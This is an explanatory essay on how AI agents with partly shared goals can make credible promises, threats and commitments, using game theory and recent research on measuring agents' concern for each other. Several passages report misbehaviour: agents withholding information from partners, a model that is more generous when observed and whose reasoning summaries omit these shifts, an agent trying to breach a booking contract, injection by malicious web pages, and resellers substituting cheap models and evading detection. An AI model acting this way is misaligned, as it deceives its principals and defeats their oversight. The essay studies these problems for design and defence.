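# Promises, commitment devices and threats among AI agents with partly shared goals

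## What promises, threats and commitments are

A promise is a statement that the speaker will do something another party wants. A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm another party unless it complies. A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do, and it can make a promise or a threat credible. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people, firms and states in mind. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal), because these agents increasingly work alongside one another and draw on the same resources. Most of them are not enemies, and two agents may serve the same company and want much the same thing, which raises the question of why either would need to bind itself or fear the other.

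The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated this mixture of common and opposed interests as the normal case. He thought pure conflict was rare even in war, and his subject included "partners who distrust or disagree with each other" as much as enemies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction among AI systems that ought to cooperate but fail to. It calls the failure miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. Agents that share some goals and differ on others can fail in both ways.

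### Two agents and one compute budget

Suppose a company's design and sales departments each have an AI agent, and the two agents share a budget of computing time. Each agent can restrain itself or take all it can. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent, by that agent's own goals. The payoffs below are material, meaning that they count only what an agent gets for its own task and leave out any concern for the other agent. Each cell lists the design agent's payoff first.

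| | Sales agent restrains itself | Sales agent takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| Design agent restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Design agent takes all it can | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents share an interest, since both prefer the 3 each gets when both show restraint to the 1 each gets when both take all they can. But taking is the design agent's best reply, meaning the option that gives it most for a given choice by the other, whatever the sales agent does. If the sales agent restrains itself, the design agent gets 5 by taking and 3 by restraint. If the sales agent takes all it can, the design agent gets 1 by taking and 0 by restraint. The same holds for the sales agent.

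An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. A pair of actions (a₁\*, a₂\*) is an equilibrium if u₁(a₁\*, a₂\*) ≥ u₁(a₁, a₂\*) for every action a₁ open to the first agent, where u₁ is that agent's payoff, and if the matching condition holds for the second agent. The only equilibrium in the table is the cell where both agents take all they can and get 1 each.

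Suppose the agents can talk before they act, and the design agent says that it will restrain itself. A promise or threat is credible if its maker would carry it out when the time came. This promise is not credible, because breaking it gains the design agent 2 if the sales agent has held back and 1 if it has not, and the sales agent can work this out. Neither agent needs to be malicious or confused for the promise to fail. It fails even though both would be better off if it held, which is why agents with much in common may still need to bind themselves.

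A penalty can make restraint the better choice. Suppose the design agent forfeits p points whenever it takes all it can. If its partner restrains itself, the design agent does better by restraining itself too when 5 − p is less than 3, so p must be more than 2. If its partner takes everything, p need only be more than 1. Schelling used a small table to show that a penalty below the threshold doesn't change the choice of the agent bound by it. It also doesn't help the design agent to bind itself alone and without conditions, because the sales agent would then take everything and leave it with 0. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) works out who must be able to promise in games of this kind. If the two agents choose at the same moment, both must. If one moves first, it is enough that the second can promise to answer restraint with restraint. The first mover then restrains itself because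 it expects 3 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.

Other payoffs bring other difficulties, and an agent that gives some weight to its partner's payoff may be playing a different game from the one its material payoffs describe. Five small games cover most of the ground:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: the game in the table, where taking is always the best reply although both agents prefer mutual restraint to mutual taking.
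- Stag Hunt: restraint is the best reply to restraint, but a poor bet for an agent that doubts its partner.
- Battle of the Sexes: the agents must settle on the same option, say a file format, and each prefers a different one.
- Chicken: each agent wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome for both comes when neither does.
- Hi-Lo: the agents do well only if they choose alike, and they agree on which common choice is the better one.

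### Why fewer options can be worth more

An agent can gain by giving up options, as Schelling illustrated with a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so she has little reason to believe the buyer when he says he will go no higher. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and the seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

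This tactic can fail in two ways. First, the seller may offer the third party a small sum to call off the bet, so the buyer needs a third party that is hard to reach or hard to persuade. Second, the seller may have made a similar bet on a price of $19,000 before hearing of the buyer's, in which case there is no sale. Committing this way amounts to moving first, and it works only if the other side learns of it in time.

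The game of Chicken is a simple example of the same logic. Two drivers head towards each other, and if one visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the example to AI assistants, arguing that those that commit more credibly are more likely to get a good outcome for their own principals, potentially at the expense of others.

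The house buyer's bet helps him because the seller cannot cancel it. By contrast, the party who receives a promise can enforce or waive it. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list being open to lawsuits among a company's privileges. A company that could not be sued would have trouble borrowing, because lenders could not enforce its promise to repay.

In Schelling's strict sense, an agent makes a threat when it announces that it will do something it would rather not do. If the sales agent announces that it will take all it can whenever the design agent does, it is only giving a warning, because taking is its best reply anyway. To make a threat, it needs a move that hurts both agents. Suppose it can also freeze the budget, which leaves each agent with −1, and that it acts after the design agent. It demands restraint from the design agent, intends to take everything itself, and says it will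 freeze the budget if the design agent refuses. If the design agent believes this, it gives in, because restraint leaves it with 0 and a freeze leaves it with −1. The sales agent then gets 5 instead of the 1 it would have had without the threat.

But if the design agent refuses and takes all it can, the sales agent gets −1 from freezing the budget and 1 from taking what it can too, so without a penalty for backing down it would not carry out its threat. That penalty must be more than 2, the same as the one that made the design agent's promise credible.

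Schelling observed that the maker of a promise has to give something up when the promise works, whereas the maker of a threat has to do so when the threat fails. The design agent that keeps its promise gives up the 2 points it could have gained by cheating. The sales agent whose threat succeeds never freezes the budget and loses nothing. A promise that is larger than necessary therefore wastes the excess, while the excess in a threat is usually just unnecessary. Someone who threatens with a grenade when tear gas would have been enough loses nothing if the other side complies. But the threat can fail if the maker has misjudged what the other side cares about or the message hasn't arrived, and a larger threat then does more damage.

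If the company that owns both agents simply adds up their payoffs, it gets 6 when both keep promises of restraint, 5 when the threat succeeds, 2 when there is no agreement, and −2 when the threat fails. By this crude measure, successful extortion between departments is better than no agreement. But the design department gets nothing out of it, and a refusal would leave the company with −2, the lowest of the four totals.

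### Can AI agents bind themselves better than people can?

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They rely on reputation, contracts and public statements, most of which work only some of the time. Software agents might do better. Hammond and colleagues point out that other agents could in theory read an agent's code or, if they couldn't understand it, run it many times on different inputs to see how it behaves before dealing with it. An agent could also erase private information after use, which no person can reliably do. Unique identifiers and logs of past actions could let agents acquire reputations. Language models already have some of the skill required. The best models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about programs that play simple games.

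Telling an agent what to do is a much weaker measure. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out that text alone cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, be redirected by a malicious web page, or be working for somebody else. The prospect of a lawsuit keeps many people to their contracts, but it gives the agent itself no reason to comply. So they put the agent in a sandbox called the Airlock. Before every payment, booking or message, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the step complies with the contract, and a small program checks the proof before the step goes ahead.

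In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no such rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. Before signing, both sides can check which version of the Airlock's software is running, and afterwards the family can read the log. For the two agents with the compute budget, the equivalent would be a gate that blocks any job beyond the agreed share. No penalty would be necessary, because neither agent could take everything.

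Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold for every agent, including a hostile one. The proof assumes that the sandbox isolates the agent, that the tool descriptions are accurate, and that the written terms capture what the parties meant. The last assumption has long been a problem for contracts of every kind. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match.

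The case for reading an agent's own code is weaker. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that the idea of agents inspecting each other dates from a time when many people expected AI to have compact, elegant designs. Large trained networks are opaque, and having access to one is not enough to know what it will do. She suggests that people could be better partners than AI systems in this respect, since people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together, while AI systems trained separately by different methods do not. An agent might also rewrite itself to be perfectly legible after arranging something in its surroundings that defeats the purpose of reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues describe partial access as the usual situation, in which a partner can question a deployed model without seeing its weights (the learned numbers that determine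 its behaviour), or knows only which company or model family it comes from.

The agent that others inspect may also differ from the one that acts. An operator can change the code after the inspection or, as Hammond and colleagues warn, claim to run one kind of agent while running another. Something similar already happens in the resale of access to language models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-source model.

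Customers can sometimes catch this. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly put simple multiple-choice questions to a service and compared the spread of answers with that of a trusted source for the same model. Across 16 models, the test detected most complete substitutions with 250 requests, at an estimated cost of less than five US cents. However, changed settings can cause a false alarm, and a dishonest service can try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. These resellers were saving money on computing and were not breaking promises to other agents. A bargaining partner would be in a worse position than their customers, because the test needs a trusted copy of the model, and there may be none for another company's private agent.

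On this evidence, commitments held outside the agent, in a gate or with a third party, deserve more trust for now than commitments that consist of the agent's own code. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that mutual code-reading had yet to find practical applications. Doubts about code-based commitments matter less inside a single company, which controls the machines both agents run on and can check for itself what is running.

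Whatever makes promises credible may do the same for threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better for a hacker who can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. Leskelä is more hopeful, arguing that cooperative commitments should be easier to establish than threats. Checking a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has good reason not to make that effort. She makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats. This exception may be a large one, because freezing a budget, for example, is easy to automate.

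Whoever sets up such agents first has to establish how far their interests coincide, because that determines which game they are in. If their objectives are identical, no agent gains by breaking its word, and the remaining difficulty is getting them to choose the same option. If their objectives coincide only in part, it is worth finding out whether talk alone is enough before adding a binding device. Choosing such a device raises the questions of which threats it would make credible, what agents could gain by making them, and how to protect the agents from them. The last step is to test the actual agents on tasks that conflict, since a model may not play the game its designers had in mind.

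## Working out how far the agents' interests coincide

To work out which game two agents are in, an analyst can list each agent's possible actions and the material payoffs for every combination of them. The next step is to adjust those payoffs for the weight each agent gives to the other's payoff, then find each agent's best reply to each of the other's actions. The list should include actions that nobody wants the agents to take. A table with only restraint and taking would not show that the sales agent could threaten to freeze the budget.

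The payoffs also need a common scale. A selfish agent's best replies depend only on how it ranks the outcomes, but an agent that also counts the other's payoff has to compare the sizes of their gains and losses. If one department measures success in hours saved and the other in euros, somebody has to decide how many euros an hour is worth.

### Adding concern for the other agent

The simplest way to represent concern for another agent is a single number, α. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, writes an agent's overall payoff as

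uᵢ = xᵢ + αᵢxⱼ,

where xᵢ is the agent's own material payoff and xⱼ is the other's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish. If both agents have α = 1, each maximises the sum of the two material payoffs, so they have the same objective. Going beyond 1 can backfire. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) warns that an agent that counts the other's reward for much more than its own may learn to behave in a way that is bad for itself and lowers the total as well.

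Call the material payoffs T for taking alone, R when both show restraint, P when both take, and S for showing restraint alone. With the weight added, an agent's payoffs are:

| | Other restrains itself | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent restrains itself | R + αR | S + αT |
| Agent takes | T + αS | P + αP |

If the other agent restrains itself, restraint is a best reply when R + αR ≥ T + αS, which gives α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). If the other agent takes, restraint is a best reply when S + αT ≥ P + αP, which gives α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P). Each threshold is the payoff the agent loses by restraining itself, divided by the payoff the other agent gains.

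In the compute budget example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Restraint is the best reply to taking once α reaches (1 − 0)/(5 − 1) = 1/4, and the best reply to restraint once α reaches (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. Below 1/4 the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 2/3 each agent restrains itself whatever the other does, so neither needs to promise anything.

Between 1/4 and 2/3 the game becomes Chicken. These are the payoffs when both agents have α = 1/2, with the design agent's first:

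| | Sales agent restrains itself | Sales agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Design agent restrains itself | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Design agent takes | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each agent now wants to take if the other holds back and to hold back if the other takes. If the sales agent commits to taking before the design agent has chosen, the design agent holds back, because it gets 2.5 that way and only 1.5 if it also takes. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* calls Chicken a pre-emption game because it has two equilibria, one for each player who could move first.

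The sales agent can therefore gain by committing first to taking, because the design agent has some concern for it. A selfish design agent would respond by taking too, so the sales agent would gain nothing by committing first. With α = 1/2, the design agent gives way partly for the sales agent's sake. The same concern makes it reluctant to punish, which matters for threats.

### The same weight can produce a different game

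Now change two of the payoffs, so that an agent gets 4 by taking alone and each gets 2 when both take. R is still 3 and S is still 0. Restraint is the best reply to restraint once α reaches (4 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, but it is not a best reply to taking until α reaches (2 − 0)/(4 − 2) = 1. Between 1/3 and 1 the game is a Stag Hunt. With α = 1/2 for both agents, the payoffs are:

| | Sales agent restrains itself | Sales agent takes |
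|---|---|---|
| Design agent restrains itself | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 4 |
| Design agent takes | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

Neither agent gains by breaking a promise of restraint if the other keeps its promise, so the promises don't have to be binding. Each agent only needs to be confident enough that the other will hold back. Suppose the design agent thinks the sales agent will hold back with probability q. If the design agent holds back, it gains 0.5 when the sales agent does too and loses 1 when it doesn't, so restraint is worthwhile if q is at least 2/3. With α = 0.8, q only needs to be about 0.22. The more the agents care about each other, the less confident each needs to be, although both taking is still an equilibrium.

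The two examples differ because a different temptation is larger in each. T − R is what an agent gains by exploiting a partner that holds back, and P − S is what it loses by holding back when its partner doesn't. Hashidate calls these greed and fear. If greed is larger, as in the compute budget (2 against 1), raising α first turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. If fear is larger, as in the second example (1 against 2), the game first becomes a Stag Hunt. If they are equal, the thresholds coincide and there is no intermediate game. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed and fear are equal, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and both thresholds at 1/3.

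Heckathorn (1996) describes a similar split in collective action. Changing the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma in one direction turns it into Chicken, which creates a bargaining problem over who gives way. Changing them in the opposite direction turns it into an assurance game, also called a Stag Hunt.

The correlation between two agents' payoffs is not a reliable guide to which commitment device they need. An Alignment Forum discussion, *Open problem: how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2*, includes a suggestion to measure alignment by this correlation, which is −1 when the agents' interests are opposed and +1 when they coincide. At α = 1/2, the correlation across the four outcomes is about 0.24 in the Chicken table and about −0.08 in the Stag Hunt table. The agents in the Stag Hunt are less aligned by this measure, but only they can manage without a binding device.

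The pattern of best replies is a better guide. The table below assumes that both agents have the same α.

| Game | Best replies | What the agents need |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Taking, whatever the other does | Binding promises of restraint from both, or a conditional one from the second mover if they act in turn |
| Chicken | The opposite of what the other does | Binding restraint or a rule about who gives way, and protection against an agent that commits first to taking |
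| Stag Hunt | The same as the other, and both prefer mutual restraint | Assurance that the other will hold back |
| No dilemma | Restraint, whatever the other does | Nothing |
| Battle of the Sexes | The same as the other, but they disagree about which option is better | A way to settle on one option, such as taking turns |
| Hi-Lo | The same as the other, and they agree about which option is better | A reason for each to expect the other to choose it |

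Raising α doesn't solve every problem in the table. Suppose the design agent gets 3 and the sales agent gets 2 if both choose one file format, they get 2 and 3 if both choose the other, and both get 0 if they choose differently. With α = 1, agreeing on either format is worth 5 to each agent, so they no longer disagree about which is better, but they can still choose different formats and get 0.

A model with only two options can also make the required α look too low. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask what fraction of the group's total payoff must be added to each player's own payoff to make the group's best outcome an equilibrium. Adding a fraction a is equivalent to a weight of α = a/(1 + a). In some games, including a tragedy of the commons in which players choose how much of a shared resource to use, no finite fraction is enough, so no α below 1 is enough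 either. Near the best total, an agent that uses slightly more still benefits, while the group's total falls by almost nothing. Two agents that can take any share of a budget may therefore need a cap even if they care about each other a good deal.

### Setting the weight by sharing rewards

A designer can sometimes choose α rather than discover it. Willis and colleagues propose a contract under which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and passes the rest to the other. An agent that maximises its total after these transfers gives weight s to its own original reward and 1 − s to the other's, which is equivalent to setting α = (1 − s)/s. In the compute budget example, restraint is the better choice in every case if each agent keeps less than 60% of its reward.

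With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an agent is indifferent between restraint and taking when the other takes, even if they split their payoffs equally. If each keeps just under 75% of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other, restraint is the best reply to restraint, so assurance that the other will show restraint can be enough. Willis and colleagues want restraint to be best whatever the others do, so their measure requires more sharing than agents that can reassure each other need.

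With more than two agents, how much of its reward each can keep depends on who shares with whom. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, where each can help only the next one. If every player shares equally with the other two, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward and still have an incentive to help. If each shares only with the player who can help it, each can keep up to 3/4.

Such a contract needs a reward that both sides value equally and a way to enforce the transfer. A company that owns both agents can skip the contract and score each agent on the weighted sum, but this only works if the agents pursue their scores.

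### Estimating the weight from instructions, training and choices

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* distinguishes between an agent failing to act on its principal's preferences and agents failing to work well together. The distinction matters when filling in the payoff table, because a table based on what the two departments want will describe the wrong game if their agents want something else.

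The obvious first step is to read the agents' instructions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested how far instructions can be trusted as a guide to agents' interests. Ten agents running on the same model had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the system's overall revenue. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, so any α above zero would have made sending the better choice.

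OpenAI's o3 nevertheless completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative policy, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. The agents were withholding information or sending it late. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information. These models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the same method can still be used to separate unwillingness from incompetence.

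The way agents were trained is also evidence of how far their interests coincide. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that AI companies will train instances of their models jointly to coordinate, and says that agents from different companies may have competing interests. If a developer rewards every agent for the team's total, it rewards them as though α were 1. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) shows that this is the same as having each of n agents keep 1/n of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. But an agent may have learned a narrower goal than the one the developer rewarded, or may not extend its concern to partners it never trained with.

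The most direct evidence comes from the agents' choices. For example, the design agent could be offered a trade in which it gives up 1 point and the sales agent gains x. It does better by accepting when αx is more than 1. If it accepts at x = 2 and refuses at x = 1.6, its α is between 1/2 and 5/8. If the sales agent's α is also in that range, the compute budget is a game of Chicken.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) ran a similar experiment with three recent models. They told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform, that it had to earn credits to pay for its computing, and that the platform would shut down any instance whose balance fell below zero. The model then chose between packages of tasks that earned different amounts for itself and another instance. GPT Sol 5.6 valued the other instance's credits as highly as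 its own when the prompt described that instance as its continuation, as a fork of itself, or as a model with similar goals. It valued other partners' credits less. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly all its partners' credits as highly as its own.

However, an agent might give up credits for reasons other than concern for the recipient. It might expect a favour in return, or it might help another agent because that agent will go on to pursue the same goal. Perrault and Wilder therefore compared choices that the other instance would never hear about with choices that future partners could see. GPT Sol 5.6 was more generous with credits when its choices were public, which suggests that some of its generosity was meant to build a reputation. Publicity made little difference to Fable's choices. When the prompt said that the model was in a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, GPT Sol 5.6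 became much less generous and Fable began to favour its own copies.

Several of GPT Sol 5.6's shifts barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning, so asking a model for its reasons or reading them would have missed some of these shifts. Perrault and Wilder think that current models don't yet have firm dispositions in these matters. For now, α is best treated as specific to a model, setting and partner, and measured for that combination.

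Questionnaires are a poor substitute. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models a set of standard tests in which a player divides money between itself and another player. The same models then played three games about shared resources, each with a partner that followed a rule stated in the prompt.

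To infer preferences from play, the researchers found the weights that made the observed choices most probable. They estimated limited foresight, a habit of repeating moves, and random slips at the same time, so that a model that contributes little because it doesn't plan ahead wouldn't look selfish. With no instructions about what to value, the models weighted both players about equally in the tests (α of about 1), but in the games their α was close to 0. In the compute budget case, an α of 1 would make any commitment unnecessary, while an α of 0 would leave the agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

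The gap remained in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in another, so there is reason to measure α in games that resemble the real task. Instructions moved the models in the intended direction, but not precisely. Instructions meant to produce weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on material payoffs, rather than on equality or the environment, led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. A sentence in a prompt therefore can't reliably put an agent just above a threshold.

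A figure for one model is also a poor guide to other models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of copies of a single model played a contribution game without talking. The cooperation rate was 100% for Claude, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen.

Other preferences can matter too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers models' attitudes to risk from the probabilities they assign to options on a menu, and finds that these attitudes vary enough to change how a model would invest. In a Stag Hunt, a cautious agent may want more assurance than α alone would suggest. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* lists spite and dislike of inequality among people's preferences about others' payoffs, and a single positive weight can't represent either one.

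The thresholds also depend on how an agent's concern for others is modelled. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the logarithms of payoffs, which gives more weight to agents who have little. Logarithms need positive numbers, so we add 1 to each payoff in the compute budget example. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium at an α of about 0.29, compared with 2/3 when the payoffs are simply added.

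### When the agents differ, or misjudge each other

Two agents can have different values of α, and averaging them can be misleading. Suppose that in the compute budget the design agent has α = 0.8 and the sales agent has α = 0. The sales agent takes and the design agent holds back without a contest, giving them material payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively, even though the average α of 0.4 suggests Chicken. Only the sales agent has to be bound, because the design agent will restrain itself.

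With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the same pair would both take, because 0.8 is too low to make restraint the best reply to taking. Binding only the sales agent is again enough, as long as the design agent knows about it.

Two agents running on the same model can still have different objectives or weigh them differently, because their payoffs depend on the tasks they receive. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies of one model came into conflict when their tasks were incompatible.

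Agents can also fail to notice an interest they share. In *Trilemma* (2026), two agents worked for different people, Alice and Carol, who both wanted to avoid being paired with a colleague, Bob. In most of the 88 runs searched for cooperation between the agents, their private messages were ordinary haggling over who should give up a claim. In four runs described in more detail, the agents that cooperated most were also the most ready to suppose that the other was avoiding Bob too.

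Hashidate shows why such beliefs matter. When fear is larger than greed and neither player knows the other's α, there can be one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does, even with the same payoffs and the same accurate information about how altruistic players tend to be. A designer who works out that two agents are in a Stag Hunt should therefore tell them.

Any estimate of α will be rough, so it makes sense to compare a range of values with the thresholds. If both agents' weights are somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the compute budget is a game of Chicken across that whole range, and further measurement would not change the choice of device. A range from 0.5 to 0.8 includes the threshold at 2/3, so the agents might need a binding device or no device at all. If a cap on computing time has little downside, imposing it is easier than estimating α more precisely.

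## Identical objectives: how agents come to choose the same option

Two agents with the same objective (α = 1) can still do badly, because each can know what the other wants without knowing what it will do.

Suppose the design and sales agents each have to store half of a joint report and can't exchange messages first. The report is worth 2 to each agent if both halves go on the fast server, 1 if both go on the slow server, and nothing if the halves are on different servers. This is a game of Hi-Lo, with the fast server as High and the slow one as Low.

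| | Sales agent chooses High | Sales agent chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Design agent chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Design agent chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, show that the standard assumptions of game theory don't imply that players will choose High, even though that choice looks too obvious to need an argument.

### Why best replies do not lead to High

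The design agent gets 2 if both agents choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ. Its best reply is therefore to match the sales agent's choice, which it has to predict.

The design agent may assume that the sales agent is rational, but in standard theory this means only that the sales agent will choose its best reply to whatever it expects from the design agent. It will choose High if it expects the design agent to choose High, which the design agent will do if it expects the sales agent to choose High, and so on. Common knowledge of rationality (each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on) extends this reasoning but doesn't give either agent an initial reason to expect High. Every step also holds if "Low" replaces "High" throughout.

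Both matching cells are equilibria, and both agents prefer the one worth 2. But an agent looking for its best reply never compares those two cells. As *Group-Based Reasons for Action* points out, the agent holds the other's choice fixed and compares outcomes within a column of the table.

The design agent could decide if it knew the probability p that the sales agent will choose High. If the sales agent otherwise chooses Low, the design agent gets 2p on average from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better when p is more than 1/3. That threshold is low, but assuming the agents are rational isn't enough to determine p.

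Lack of information does not justify setting p at 1/2, which would make High the better choice. Gold and Colman (2018) explain why in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. If this argument for High were sound, the sales agent could follow it too and would choose High for certain, so p would not be 1/2.

Making each agent care more about the other doesn't help either. The two agents' payoffs are equal in every cell, so adding α times the other's payoff to an agent's own multiplies every payoff by 1 + α. With α = 1 the payoffs become 4, 2 and 0, and the agents face the same problem as before.

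Shared objectives can remove a conflict and still leave this problem in place. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 8 if both show restraint and 6 if both take. If only one takes, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. By the formula from the previous section, restraint becomes a best reply to taking only when α reaches (6 − 0)/(10 − 6) = 1.5. If both agents maximise their average payoff, which amounts to α = 1, mutual restraint is worth 8, mutual taking 6, and a mixture 5. Neither agent is then tempted to exploit the other's restraint, but both taking is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to restraint alone would lower the average from 6 to 5.

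### When every agent acts rightly and the result is worse

The philosopher Donald Regan found the same gap in act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. In an example from *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980), two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button. The world is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Neither can influence the other.

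Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has acted rightly under the theory, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0, but the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. Both pushing would also have satisfied the theory. Regan concludes that the best outcome for a group requires all its members to act rightly in this sense, but that their doing so doesn't guarantee it.

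Some act-utilitarians replied that two well-meaning people who understood the situation and each other would obviously push. Regan didn't deny that pushing is obvious in some sense, but he argued that act-utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, then under act-utilitarianism Whiff shouldn't push either.

The best outcome can require two people in identical positions to act differently. Regan shows this by changing the values in the Whiff and Poof example so that the world is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. So the theory can't be defended by arguing that Whiff and Poof must receive the same instruction because their positions are identical, and that this instruction must be to push.

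His remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, gives each agent a procedure:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort to bring about the best outcome.
2. Work out which other agents are also willing, understand the situation and can recognise one another as willing.
3. Work out what everyone else will do, or how they would respond.
4. Find the best combination of actions for the willing agents, given what the others will do.
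5. Do one's own part in it.

If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure, they both push. If Whiff finds that Poof is unwilling and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either, as act-utilitarianism also prescribes.

Regan wants a theory under which those who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best outcome they can produce together. He also proves, more generally, that no theory can guarantee this if it only specifies which act each agent should perform. It must also specify something about how agents should decide. In the two-server example, both agents may therefore have the right objective and be very good at pursuing it, yet still leave the report on the slow server.

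Hayward's *Doing Our Best* (2023) traces the difficulty to treating other people's behaviour as fixed. What other moral agents will do depends partly on what they think they ought to do, so moral guidance can't consist only of reacting to their behaviour.

Concern for others can also create a coordination problem that selfish agents wouldn't have, as *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) argues with a simple model. Suppose we change the server example so that an agent gets 3 on the fast server whatever the other does, while on the slow server it gets 2 if the other is there too and 0 if it is alone. Selfish agents both choose the fast server, for a total of 6. Now suppose that both agents care only about the total and that each expects the other to use the slow server. Switching alone to the fast server would raise an agent's own payoff by 1 and lower the other's by 2, so both use the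 slow server, for a total of 4.

The same paper finds that agents who care about each other, but care more about themselves, can end up with a lower total than selfish agents even when there is no coordination problem. Raising α only part of the way may therefore lower the total, so a designer who does this should check the resulting equilibria.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed a different answer, called team reasoning. In *Thinking as a Team* (1993), Sugden started from the fact that many public goods and charities depend on voluntary contributions from thousands of people, which is hard to explain by self-interest. Hi-Lo is central to Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006). In both versions, an agent asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" It looks for the combination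 of actions that is best for the group, then does its part.

Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as an argument with four premises:

1. I am a member of a group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, meaning that each thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants to maximise the group's payoff, U.
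4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.

The conclusion is that I should do my part in A. In Hi-Lo, U is naturally the payoff the two agents share. High and High gives 2, more than any other combination, so each agent should choose High. This conclusion does not depend on the other agent doing its part, so neither agent has to start the chain of expectations about the other.

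Ordinary individual reasoning has the same form. If the group has only one member, the conclusion is that this member should choose whatever best serves its own objective. Gold and Sugden conclude that anyone who accepts the individual version has little reason to reject the group version, unless they think groups can't be agents. But nobody can use both at once to decide the same question, because the agent is "I" in one set of premises and "we" in the other.

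Team reasoning can select an option only when one combination is uniquely best, as the fourth premise requires. In the earlier file-format example, agents with α = 1 valued both formats equally, so no choice follows from the argument. To choose the same format, the agents would need a convention or some feature that makes one format stand out.

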